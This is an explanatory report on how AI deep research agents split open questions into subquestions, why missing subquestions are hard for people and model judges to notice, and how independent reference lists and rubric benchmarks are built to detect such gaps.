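# Detecting skipped subquestions when AI agents break down open research questions

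## How research agents split a question, and where a part can go missing

A deep research agent is an AI system that answers a broad question by planning, searching, reading and writing a long report. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each offer one. A question such as whether a city should buy electric buses is too big for a single search, so the agent first splits it into subquestions, smaller questions whose answers form part of the full answer. The written list or tree of subquestions is called the agent's research plan, or decomposition.

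The agent searches for what its plan contains, so if the plan lacks a subquestion that the answer needs, the agent usually never investigates it. This gap, a planning omission, is easy to miss because the finished report can be accurate and well sourced on everything it covers. To find such gaps, evaluators compare the plan with a reference list of subquestions or criteria that someone wrote independently of the plan.

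### From question to report

OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes the usual steps. The user describes the outcome they want and may limit the sources to certain websites or files. ChatGPT sometimes asks clarifying questions, then proposes a plan that the user can edit before the research begins. The user can interrupt the research, and when it finishes they get a report with citations and a history of the agent's activity.

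Google's agent follows much the same loop of planning, searching, reading and repeating. According to its developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a typical task takes about 80 search queries, and most tasks should finish within 20 minutes. Plan review is off by default, so unless a developer turns it on, nobody sees the plan before the agent acts on it.

Anthropic divides the work among several agents. In *Anthropic*, a blog post that quotes the company's own account, Willison (2025) describes a lead agent that saves its plan to memory and gives subtasks to three to five subagents, which search in parallel. Each subagent gets an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. These boundaries make the original split more important, because a subagent told to study purchase prices has no reason to check whether the bus depot has a strong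 enough grid connection.

This activity leaves an execution record of searches, pages read and intermediate notes, but outsiders do not always get a usable one. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct commercial agents' records from the agents' web pages because those products generally lacked structured logs.

### Parallel, sequential and tree-based plans

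Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, a survey of the field, sort planning methods into parallel, sequential and tree-based.

In parallel planning, the agent writes all its subquestions in one pass and can then research them at the same time. This is fast, but the agent typically can't revise the list based on what it finds, so it won't add a subquestion it missed, such as one about depot charging. It also treats subquestions as independent even when one depends on another.

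A sequential planner writes each new subquestion after seeing the results of earlier ones. ReSP, one system in the survey, checks whether the evidence so far is sufficient and, if it isn't, writes a new subquestion aimed at the gap, without repeating earlier ones. Sequential planning takes more time and computation, and early mistakes can carry forward, but the agent can repair an omission if something it reads mentions the missing topic. Whether that happens depends a lot on which searches the agent runs. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) compared five runs for each question on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and measured how much the runs' search queries overlapped. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third. Because the runs diverge this much, the next run may well cover a subquestion that one run missed.

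Tree-based planning treats each subquestion as a node that the agent can split further. The agent explores some branches, prunes others and backtracks when a path looks poor. RAG-Star, another system that Shi and colleagues describe, repeatedly picks the most promising node, adds a subquestion and a tentative answer beneath it, scores the addition against retrieved documents, and passes the score back up the tree. Tree-based planning allows subquestions to depend on one another or be worked on in parallel, but good tree planners are hard to train. A missing branch near the root is serious because all the subquestions that would have come under it are missing too.

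Working agents mix these styles. Anthropic's lead agent splits the question into largely parallel parts at the start. Each subagent then works sequentially, deciding after each result what to look for next.

### Why an open question has no single correct breakdown

Some questions largely determine the plan for answering them. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) uses one that asks how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. The agent needs the date of the signing (17 September 1978), the president (Jimmy Carter), his wife (Rosalynn Carter) and her birth date (18 August 1927), which gives an age of 51. Plans for even this question can vary, as *MoNaCo* (2025), a dataset of complex factual questions, notes that one question may have several valid decompositions at different levels of detail. But every workable plan must find the same two dates.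 An agent that forgets the birth date cannot compute an age from its research, so the missing answer reveals the gap. In Turali and colleagues' system, an agent that hits such a gap can propose the missing subquestion, and the planner then revises the plan.

Open questions lack this built-in sign that a part is missing. Rosset, Chung and colleagues (2024) collected about 96,000 open questions from search engine logs for *Researchy Questions* and had GPT-4 break each one down without looking anything up. For a question about the economic benefits of public transport, GPT-4 wrote four main subquestions: what public transport is, what its direct benefits are, what its indirect benefits are, and how the benefits compare with the costs. An economist could just as reasonably split the question by who gains, with separate parts for riders, employers, landlords and taxpayers.

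Nothing in GPT-4's breakdown, including the smaller questions beneath the four main ones, asks about rents or property values. This omission matters because one of the pages that real users had clicked for this question estimated that raising transit ridership by 10 percent would raise office rents by no more than 0.5 percent, even in cities with many offices in the centre. Rosset and colleagues present this estimate as an example of a pivotal fact. An agent following the breakdown might still find it while researching indirect benefits, but a plan with a part about landlords would have directed the agent to look for it.

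Rosset and colleagues use "known unknowns" for factual questions, where it is clear what information is missing, and "unknown unknowns" for open questions, where it isn't. Decomposing an open question is an attempt to turn an unclear need into a list of clear ones, but the list can only include what the planner thought of. GPT-4 wrote an average of 14.3 subquestions for the paper's open questions, compared with 3.8 for HotpotQA, a dataset of factual questions that require connecting several facts. Rosset and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to define or measure the quality of subquestions.

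*Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) argues that deep research is defined by the large number of concepts the search must branch into, and that the long report at the end is incidental. By this definition, an agent that skips a branch has failed at the central part of the task, even if it writes up the rest well.

Some evidence suggests that agents rely on the user to name the parts of a question. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 tasks, each worded in several ways. One wording names the aspects to analyse, and another is a short everyday question that leaves them out. The same grading criteria apply to both. Across ten models with search tools, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were about 0.16 lower for the short question. GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 0.86 to 0.67 and MiniMax-M2.5 from 0.67 to 0.42. Poor planning probably explains only part of the drop.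 The criteria fit the detailed wording, so a fair answer to the short question might not need to meet all of them. The graders also saw final reports, which can lack material for reasons other than planning.

Wang and colleagues use criteria that specify what an answer must cover, and they let the agent choose how to get there. A reader can therefore check a plan even though a question has no single correct breakdown. For example, a plan can include or miss office rents whether it is organised by type of benefit or by who gains.

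### An invented example: the city's buses

In this invented example, a city asks a deep research agent, "Should a mid-sized city replace its diesel buses with electric ones?" The agent plans six subquestions: cost, range, emissions, air quality, subsidies and future trends. The reference list has ten items.

| Reference list | Nearest subquestion in the agent's plan |
|---|---|
| 1. Lifetime cost | Cost |
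| 2. Winter range | Range |
| 3. Depot charging and grid capacity | None |
| 4. Emissions including power generation | Emissions |
| 5. Air quality | Air quality |
| 6. Battery replacement and disposal | None |
| 7. Staff retraining | None |
| 8. Cities that paused or reversed the switch | None |
| 9. Subsidies | Subsidies |
| 10. Alternatives such as trolleybuses | None |

The plan's "future trends" item matches nothing on the reference list. Five of the ten reference items have a counterpart in the plan, but some match only loosely. For example, an agent can research range without ever asking about winter. The plan's coverage, which is the share of reference items it addresses, therefore depends on how strict the matching is.

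Read without the left-hand column, the plan looks respectable. It has money, engineering and the environment in it, and even a look ahead.

### Where a subquestion can drop out

Depot charging will be missing from the final report if the agent never planned to look into it. Subsidies are in the plan but could still go missing. The agent might run out of time before searching for them, give up after two fruitless searches, or find the terms of a national grant scheme and then leave them out of the report. The omission looks the same to a reader in each case, but the remedies differ: a better plan, more persistent research, or better use of what the agent has already found.

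An agent's plan can leave out even parts of the question that the user names. Zhan and colleagues split each user's query into its separate restrictions, such as "full-time" in a request for job listings, and checked whether any step the agent planned during its run addressed them. The share of neglected restrictions ranged from about 4% for OpenAI's agent to 28% for Salesforce's. The 100 test queries were likely to cause agents to make mistakes, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. But the method checks only for what the user wrote. The bus question doesn't mention depots, so the method wouldn't flag a plan that left out depot charging.

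Detecting parts lost between planning and reporting requires comparing the plan, the execution record and the report. An agent's own summary is a poor substitute for the record, because *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that such summaries mention only about one action in eleven. To isolate losses at the writing stage, *DRBench Pro* (2026) measured how much of the required knowledge seven models retrieved on 24 cases, and how much of that reached their final reports. Qwen3.8 Max kept the most, at 65.6% of the knowledge it had retrieved. Some of the missing third may have been sensibly left out, since a report cannot hold everything, but checking only the report would have made it look as if the model never found that material.

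If the plan leaves out depot charging, the searches and the report will normally leave it out too, and counting this as three failures would be misleading. *Explore Before Committing* usefully assigns each failed run to the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. About 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp went wrong while the agent was still choosing a direction, compared with around 6% on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general AI assistants. The stage at which agents fail evidently depends on the task, and we can't infer much from either figure about open questions, where there may be no wrong answer to mark a run as failed.

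If an agent plans as it goes, only its plan at the end of the research can show whether it omitted a subquestion. An agent that adds depot charging halfway through, for example, has not omitted that subquestion.

### Why planning omissions are the hardest to see

Suppose the agent carries out the six-part bus plan perfectly. It runs searches for all six subquestions, every citation supports its claim, the figures agree with each other, and the report has a section for each part of the plan. A reviewer who checks the claims against the sources, or the report against the plan, finds nothing wrong, but the city may still order forty buses that it cannot charge.

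If the agent had planned to study subsidies and then dropped them, the plan would list them, but the agent would have run no searches on them. If it had found the grant scheme and not reported it, the execution record would include the pages about the scheme. Neither the plan nor the record mentions depot charging, so only knowledge from outside the run can reveal the gap.

Many checks cover only what is present. Turali and colleagues' system checks its plan for invalid references, circular dependencies and a missing or duplicate final answer. A separate verifier then compares each finding with its evidence, but does not review the plan. These checks are reasonable for the Camp David question, but a six-part bus plan with no circular dependencies would also pass them, even if it left out part of the question.

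Error catalogues can also miss skipped subquestions. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed the catalogue in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* by examining execution records. Apart from technical faults, it lists three kinds of error for deep research: neglecting contradictions or relying too heavily on some sources, writing claims that the evidence doesn't support, and drifting away from the user's goal. It has no separate category for a subquestion that the agent never planned, probably because the omission leaves no step in the record to label. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) counts failure to cover all required subtasks as an error, but applying that label requires knowing which subtasks are required, which is often unclear for an open question.

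Fluent prose makes a missing part harder to notice. *LifeSearch* (2026), which grades reports on around 20 criteria per task, found that a fluent summary can address the broad topic and still seem coherent while leaving out required details. The graders could notice the omissions because they had the criteria to check against.

### Omissions, narrowing and declared exclusions

Leaving a subquestion out of a plan is reasonable narrowing, rather than a fault, when the user's circumstances or instructions make the subquestion unnecessary. For example, the agent can skip winter range if the city lies in the tropics, and it can skip trolleybuses if the council says in its request that it has ruled out overhead wires.

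A subquestion is core if the broad question can't be answered without it. A practical test is whether any plausible answer to the subquestion would change the recommendation. Depot charging easily passes, because a grid connection that cannot carry the load would delay or prevent the purchase. Staff retraining is more doubtful. It adds to the cost and the timetable but would rarely reverse the decision, so a reviewer could fairly treat it as follow-up. People will disagree about some subquestions, and a reference list will reflect those disagreements.

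The agent can also make a declared exclusion, which means it omits a subquestion and tells the user so. For example, a report might note that it does not examine depot charging and that the city should ask its grid operator. The broad question is still not fully answered, but the city knows what remains to be done. A remark buried in the execution record doesn't count, because the user may never read it. A statement that data are missing doesn't count either. Google advises users to instruct the agent to say when figures are unavailable, which helps with questions the agent asked and could not answer, but not with questions it never asked.

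An omission doesn't become a declared exclusion when the user approves the plan, either. A city official who approves the six bus subquestions has agreed to research those six, but has made no decision about the depot unless the plan also lists what it leaves out.

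## Why people and models miss gaps when they read only the plan

The city official who opens the six-part bus plan could add depot charging before the research starts, but would first have to notice that it is missing. People and language models both tend to overlook gaps like this until the missing part is mentioned. Psychologists studied the problem in people decades before research agents existed, and computer scientists have recently run comparable tests on language models.

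### A fault tree with branches removed

A fault tree is a diagram that splits a failure into possible causes, with broad categories at the top and specific faults beneath them. A research plan has a similar structure. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with a fault tree for a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes their method and results.

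The full tree had six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Each branch listed specific faults, such as loose terminals and lights left on for the battery branch. Ninety-three college students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches.

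Every version also had an "all other problems" category, and the instructions warned that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility. The students then imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays each category caused.

Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39.0% under starting, ignition and mischief combined. Students who couldn't see those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14.0% there. The table gives the same comparison for each group, and its last column shows how much of the hidden branches' share went to "all other problems".

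| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" expected on the pruned tree | "Other" as estimated | Missing share moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

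Most of the missing share went to the branches that the students could still see. The authors wrote that "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind." When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% and the fuel system's from 19% to 31%.

A second experiment gave the same result. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. If plans work the same way, a plan that leaves out depot charging might hide that particular risk and also make the switch to electric buses look less risky overall.

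The mechanics in the table had about 15 years of experience on average, and their expected figure comes from another 13 mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics who saw the pruned tree as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics seem to have done a little better than that, since they moved 41% of the missing share and students with the same pruned tree moved only 16%. But the groups of mechanics were very small, and the mechanics still failed to account for more than half of what was missing.

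The "expected" figures, however, come from other people's estimates, not from records of real breakdowns. If naming a branch makes people overestimate it, the full-tree group was biased too, and the pruned-tree group's error was smaller than it looks. Either way, people's estimates depended heavily on which causes the diagram named.

### Why the missing branches carried so little weight

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability, where causes that the tree doesn't name are harder to think of and so seem rarer. The second is ambiguity, where people think of a cause but assign it to a branch the tree already shows. The third is credibility, where people expect a believable tree to include the main causes and so assume that little is missing.

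To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow observed which causes people came up with and, separately, how people sorted causes into categories. They also varied how credible the cover story was. Availability was a broad problem. Where a tree's designers couldn't eliminate ambiguity, it added to the problem. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though participants had clear expectations about what a credible tree looks like.

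The word "cost" in the bus plan could be ambiguous. An official who thinks of battery replacement may assume "cost" covers it and see no gap, while the agent researches only purchase prices and fuel. The result on credibility suggests that telling users to be sceptical of a plan won't help much, because an official can thoroughly distrust the plan and still not think of the depot.

In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the domain were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but neither group adjusted fully for the missing branches. This fits the mechanics' results reasonably well.

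In the same study, people who had to generate more reasons for the failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to generate fewer. Coming up with many reasons felt harder, and they apparently took this as a sign that other causes were uncommon. People who knew little about the domain relied on how easily reasons came to mind, while those who knew more relied on the reasons themselves.

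This tendency probably carries over to research plans, but there's no good reason to expect the same percentages. Dividing 100 breakdowns among categories is a different task from reviewing a plan, and nobody in the 1978 experiments had to name the missing branches, so a reader who deliberately looks for gaps might do better. Readers of plans might also do worse, because people often turn to a deep research agent when they don't know the subject, while most drivers know roughly why cars fail to start.

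### What models miss when they compare two texts

A language model doesn't share a student's memory or experience with cars, so it might have no trouble noticing missing items. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbsenceBench* with a task that a simple program can solve. They deleted about 10% of a document's lines or numbers, gave the model both the original and the shortened version, and asked it to list exactly what was missing.

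The benchmark has 4,302 such tasks of three kinds. The model must find lines skipped in a recitation of a poem, numbers missing from a sequence, or changed lines deleted from a pull request (a proposed change to software). The original, the incomplete version and the instructions together average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is short for current models.

Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of the lines it listed that were missing. A model therefore can't get a high score by copying the whole original.

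Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average of the 14 models, at 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on pull requests, where no model scored above 40.0%. GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3%. Letting models reason at length before answering improved scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens per task, more than the length of the texts.

Models found additions much more easily than deletions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and pull requests at the same rate, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. The same models scored 56.9% lower on average at finding deletions. So they could compare two documents but had trouble noticing what was missing.

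The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues varied the share of deleted lines up to half of the document and saw this pattern most clearly in poems and number sequences. They suspect that heavy deletion leaves long continuous gaps, which a model can fill by copying from the original until it reaches a line that survived, while scattered single deletions keep interrupting the copying. A plan reviewer doesn't need to copy text, so this explanation doesn't imply that nearly complete plans are the hardest to check.

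In a final experiment, Fu and colleagues marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. Using a row of ten underscores as the marker also helped, but less.

The proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on relevant parts of its input as it writes. A deleted line leaves no position for the model to attend to. The improvement from markers fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help almost any reader.

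All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still top the ranking on the website for AbsenceBench (*Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*), so that ranking is a poor guide to current models. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of task to later models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. They also inserted stray spaces into words, as often happens in badly scanned documents.

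GPT-5.2 did best in most settings. On pull requests, all three models scored higher with a few stray spaces than with clean text, so their clean-text scores still had room to improve. Moderate corruption hurt all three, generally reducing their ability to find deletions more than insertions.

Unlike these texts, a research plan has no complete original to compare it with. Fu and colleagues expect realistic tasks without a side-by-side comparison to be harder, and they warn that a model that solves their benchmark may still handle omissions badly elsewhere. But a model reviewing the bus plan can also use what it knows about buses, while knowledge of the subject doesn't help it recover an arbitrary line of code. AbsenceBench scores therefore can't predict how often a model will notice that depot charging is missing.

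### Model judges and clinical notes

A closer comparison comes from medicine, where AI scribes draft a doctor's note from a consultation. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of the errors in such notes. To catch errors cheaply, companies use a second model, called a model judge, to read the transcript and the note and flag problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured whether these judges notice omissions.

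They first needed notes with a known gap. They couldn't use clinicians' notes as the standard, because each of the 98 they checked differed materially from its transcript. So they extracted a list of facts from each transcript, audited the list, and corrected the note to match it. They then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed or one statement added or altered. The main test used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 clean notes.

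Fox and colleagues tried eight simple judge designs, which differed in whether the judge checked only accuracy or also completeness, gave a yes/no verdict or a score, and answered once or eight times. One measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

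In real use, a judge sees one note and has no clean copy to compare it with. Its usefulness then depends on the share of flawed notes it flags and the share of good notes it flags by mistake. The table shows both rates for omissions.

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scores accuracy and completeness, eight answers combined | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes/no on accuracy and completeness, eight answers combined | 42.3% | 32.1% |
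| A judge already in commercial use, with an added instruction to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| Simple fact list, flags any fact not fully covered | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Fact list graded by importance, flags any missing critical fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists the facts and then checks them, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking about completeness mostly made the judges flag more notes, both those with gaps and those without. Combining eight answers helped slightly. An automated search for better prompts produced no improvement that held up on new notes. With the instruction to report omissions, the judge caught more gaps without raising more false alarms, but it still wrongly flagged about one clean note in eight.

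Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each one was in the note worked better. The graded version does this in separate steps, and the model that writes the list isn't given the note. It caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical, compared with 58.9% for the single prompt. Both methods are an improvement, but they still miss a large share of critical omissions.

The importance grades are needed because the simple version flagged nearly every note. It listed about 62 facts per consultation, and no normal note contains them all. A reviewer who faulted a research plan for leaving out any possible question about buses would have the same problem. Scoring each note by the share of listed facts it covers doesn't solve this either. In one test, clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, so a note that left out a drug allergy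 could still score well.

When the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, the single prompt caught only 4 of 57 omissions and the graded list caught none. A similar gap might go undetected in a plan that briefly mentions charging under "cost" but leaves out whether the depot's grid connection can carry the load.

These results warrant some caution because Fox and colleagues built their benchmark by listing facts from transcripts, which gives an advantage to methods that also list facts. They partly address this with a blinded comparison of ten notes on which the graded list and the best simple judge disagreed. A physician reviewed the notes and agreed with the list every time, but the physician was a co-author of the study, and ten notes is a small sample.

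The eight simple judges also answered without reasoning first. When Fox and colleagues let the plain scoring judge reason before answering, its result on omissions in a smaller test rose from 0.57 to 0.67, about half of the way to the 0.79 achieved by a version that checked a fact list. Judges from a second model family were also worse at detecting omissions than added or altered statements, although one of them caught about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms.

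The biggest difference between judging clinical notes and reviewing research plans is that a clinical judge has a transcript that establishes what the note should contain, while a reviewer of the bus plan has only the city's question. Even with the transcript, the clinical judge does badly unless it first turns the transcript into a list. The weakness Fox and colleagues found probably affects plan reviews too, but their detection rates don't apply to them.

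### Turning a gap into something to check

These experiments involve quite different kinds of failure. The students mainly had trouble remembering, since nothing on the page prompted them to think of the ignition system. Fu and colleagues attribute the models' failures to attention, though this remains a hypothesis. In each task, readers can examine an error in the text but have nothing to examine when something is left out, so it is much harder to tell whether anything is missing than whether the text is right.

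Naming the missing item removes this difficulty. Students who saw the ignition branch attributed 14% of the failures to it. A judge that must decide whether a note records an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, can look for that allergy in the note. Similarly, even someone who knows nothing about electricity grids can easily tell whether the bus plan includes the question of whether the depot can charge the buses.

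Having the list is only part of the solution. When Fox and colleagues gave a judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. When they required a separate verdict on each fact, the result rose to 0.79. They estimate that the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. This suggests that a reviewer with a good list of subquestions should check the plan against each one separately rather than read both and form an overall impression.

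The list must also be independent of the plan, because elaborating on the six bus subquestions would probably still not bring up the depot. A clinical list can draw its facts from medical transcripts, but for an open research question someone has to write the list from scratch.

### What this means for plan approval

When a product lets users review the plan before the research begins, they can correct what it contains. An official can delete "future trends", or explain that "range" should cover winter routes. The fault-tree experiments suggest that the official is much less likely to add a subquestion that the plan doesn't bring to mind.

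Evidence from people reviewing AI-written text is only slightly more encouraging. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so they didn't show the models' particular weakness with omissions. But they caught only about a quarter to a third of either kind, even though they were experts in the subject, unlike many users who approve a research plan.

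It would be better to test plan approval directly, since messages to patients aren't research plans. Researchers could delete a core subquestion from an agent's plan, show the plan to users, and count how many put it back. They could also insert an irrelevant subquestion and count how many users remove it. If users remove the irrelevant subquestion far more often than they restore the missing one, the approval step mainly checks what the plan includes.

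A general warning that a plan may be incomplete probably won't help much. The students in 1978 had such a warning and a category for everything else, and they still underestimated what was missing. Stating that the plan excludes depot charging should work better, although the agent can only declare exclusions it has thought of.

Users can also write down their own questions before they open the plan, so that its categories don't influence what they think of. A handful is probably enough for someone new to the subject. The 2000 study suggests that an official who struggles to think of a tenth question may conclude from the difficulty that there is little left to ask.

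## Writing an independent list of what should be asked

A user who writes down a few questions before opening the agent's plan has made a small reference list. Benchmark builders do the same on a larger scale, with paid experts and thousands of items. Both kinds of list help only if the people writing them think of questions that the agent didn't.

### What makes a list independent

The author should finish the list before seeing the plan, because the plan would narrow what they think of, as the pruned fault trees did for the students. The agent shouldn't see the list either, because it could copy the items into its plan, and a good match would then not be evidence that it plans well. Leaving the list out of the prompt isn't enough when agents can search the web, because benchmark builders often publish their criteria there. SciConBench, which tests whether agents can reach scientific conclusions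 that experts have already published, runs the agents in an environment that blocks access to the reference material.

Finally, the agent's own model shouldn't write the list. If a model leaves depot charging out of its plan, it may well leave it out of the reference list too. A human author who asks the agent's model for ideas has the same problem. A model from another company is a better choice, but probably by less than one would hope, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

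Independence doesn't make a list good. A careless author can meet all of these conditions and still forget the depot.

### Criteria written from scratch

The most laborious method is to have people write everything. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for 101 research prompts, taking ideas from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions. Contributors wrote 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 per prompt. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per prompt.

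Three people worked on each prompt. One proposed the prompt and its criteria, and a second reviewed them and worked with the first until both approved. A third then reviewed them independently and made any last changes. Sharma and colleagues didn't use a model to suggest criteria, because they were concerned that people who only check a model's list stay anchored to it. They use "expert" loosely for someone with a strong science or engineering background who is good at designing and evaluating tasks. Contributors chose subjects they were familiar with, but they weren't necessarily specialists. For the bus question, a contributor might miss something that a depot manager would put first.

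Some criteria cover points that the user explicitly asked for. Others cover implicit requirements, which a well-informed person would expect an answer to include without being asked, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Depot charging is an implicit requirement of the bus question. The remaining criteria cover synthesis, references, communication and following instructions. Most of these help little in checking a plan, because a plan has no citations or prose to judge.

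Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks a mandatory item, without which the answer is fundamentally flawed, so a mandatory item about content is close to what we have called a core subquestion. Items with weights up to 3 are optional. Negative weights penalise faults. A model judge gives each criterion a verdict of 1 (satisfied), 0.5 (partly satisfied) or 0 (not satisfied), and the score is

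score = (sum of weight × verdict over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a short list for the bus question gives depot charging a weight of 5, staff retraining 2, and "recommends a purchase without any cost figures" −4. A report scores (2.5 + 2) / 7, or 64%, if it covers retraining, partly covers charging and includes cost figures. If the same report recommended a purchase without cost figures, it would score (2.5 + 2 − 4) / 7, or 7%.

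Sharma and colleagues tested three agents. Google's scored highest at 67.7%, followed by OpenAI's at 66.4% and Perplexity's at 56.6%. When partial credit counted as failure, the scores fell to 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%.

Sharma and colleagues blame implicit requirements for much of the shortfall, but are inconsistent about how much. In their results section, they attribute 45–50% of failures to implicit requirements and synthesis together, but in their discussion they attribute 45–50% to implicit requirements alone. The joint figure is safer to use because it is the weaker claim. It is also a share of failures rather than a failure rate. Implicit requirements are one of the two largest categories in the benchmark, so they would account for many failures even if agents handled them as well as everything else.

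Newer results settle this point better. Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives separate scores for explicit and implicit requirements, in percent:

| Agent | Overall | Explicit requirements | Implicit requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 79.8 | 87.0 | 79.5 |
| ChatGPT | 74.2 | 83.6 | 70.4 |
| Claude | 72.9 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| Gemini | 64.9 | 76.4 | 60.3 |

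All four agents did worse on implicit requirements, by 7 to 16 percentage points. Meituan gave no partial credit, so the earlier 61.5% is the fair comparison for the overall scores, and the best agents have clearly improved since then. The ranking is less certain because Meituan was testing its own system, the agents weren't all scored on the same set of prompts, and Claude's overall score came from an outside source that Meituan couldn't check.

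In the original tests, most of the implicit items that agents missed were optional. For the bus question, this would mean that agents leave out things like staff retraining more often than things like depot charging. A low score for implicit requirements is therefore weak evidence that an agent has skipped something core, so an evaluator should look at the mandatory items separately.

Writing one general list and using it for every question takes less work than writing a new list each time. *DEER* (Han, Kim et al., 2026) applies the same 101 items to reports on 50 tasks, which makes the scores easy to compare. But a list that fits every task can't include items specific to one task, such as an item about depots. *DEER* therefore also has a specialist write down the content that each task requires, and a second specialist from the same field checks this guidance for omissions.

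### Criteria taken from an expert's report

For many questions, an expert has already spent weeks or months deciding what to cover. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) used 132 published expert articles to create the 132 tasks in *DeepResearch Bench II*, which have 9,430 yes/no criteria, or about 71 per task. They chose articles that rely on gathering and analysing public information rather than on physical experiments.

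A model first reads the article and drafts a task and its criteria. A model judge then grades the article against those criteria. If the article satisfies fewer than 90% of either the information criteria or the analysis criteria, the drafting model starts again. Annotators then remove redundant or illogical items and clarify the wording. Finally, specialists remove items that aren't essential to the task and add important missing ones. The specialists spent more than 400 hours on this, or about three hours per task.

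The 90% check catches criteria that the model made up, but not criteria that it missed. If the model skipped half of the article, the article would still satisfy every criterion drawn from the other half. Only the specialists' review guards against such omissions.

A model writes the first draft of these lists, but the content comes from people who never saw the agent's plan, so the lists are more independent than ones a model writes from memory. Their content is harder to keep from the agents, because the source articles are on the open web. Li and colleagues told the agents not to open these articles and gave no credit for correct points that a report took from them. They acknowledge that this didn't fully prevent leaks.

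The best agent in the original tests, OpenAI's, satisfied 45.4% of the criteria. It did much better on presentation (89.2%) than on finding information (40.0%). In September 2026 Meituan reported 51.4% for its own agent, using a different judge. That judge seems to be slightly stricter, since the same OpenAI agent scores 43.0% under it on the benchmark's official leaderboard. The top score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, which uses 130 of the tasks, is 56.1%.

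Because the criteria specify findings rather than topics, it would be wrong to conclude that agents fail to ask about half of what they should. One criterion requires the report to say that small cities lose workers because the available jobs don't match the workforce. An agent could plan to investigate why small cities lose workers, reach a different explanation and fail this criterion, even though its plan included the right question.

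Li and colleagues deliberately write their criteria this way. They object that a broader criterion, such as giving reasons for the loss of workers, tests only whether the agent planned and organised its report well. But we want to test planning when we are looking for planning omissions. An evaluator could turn each finding back into the question it answers and merge the duplicates, which would probably make the list much shorter than 71 items.

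### Model drafts that people edit

Few organisations can spend 28 hours writing a list for one question. It is much quicker to have a model propose items and people select from them. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) partly used this method to build a checklist for reports that prepare salespeople for customer meetings.

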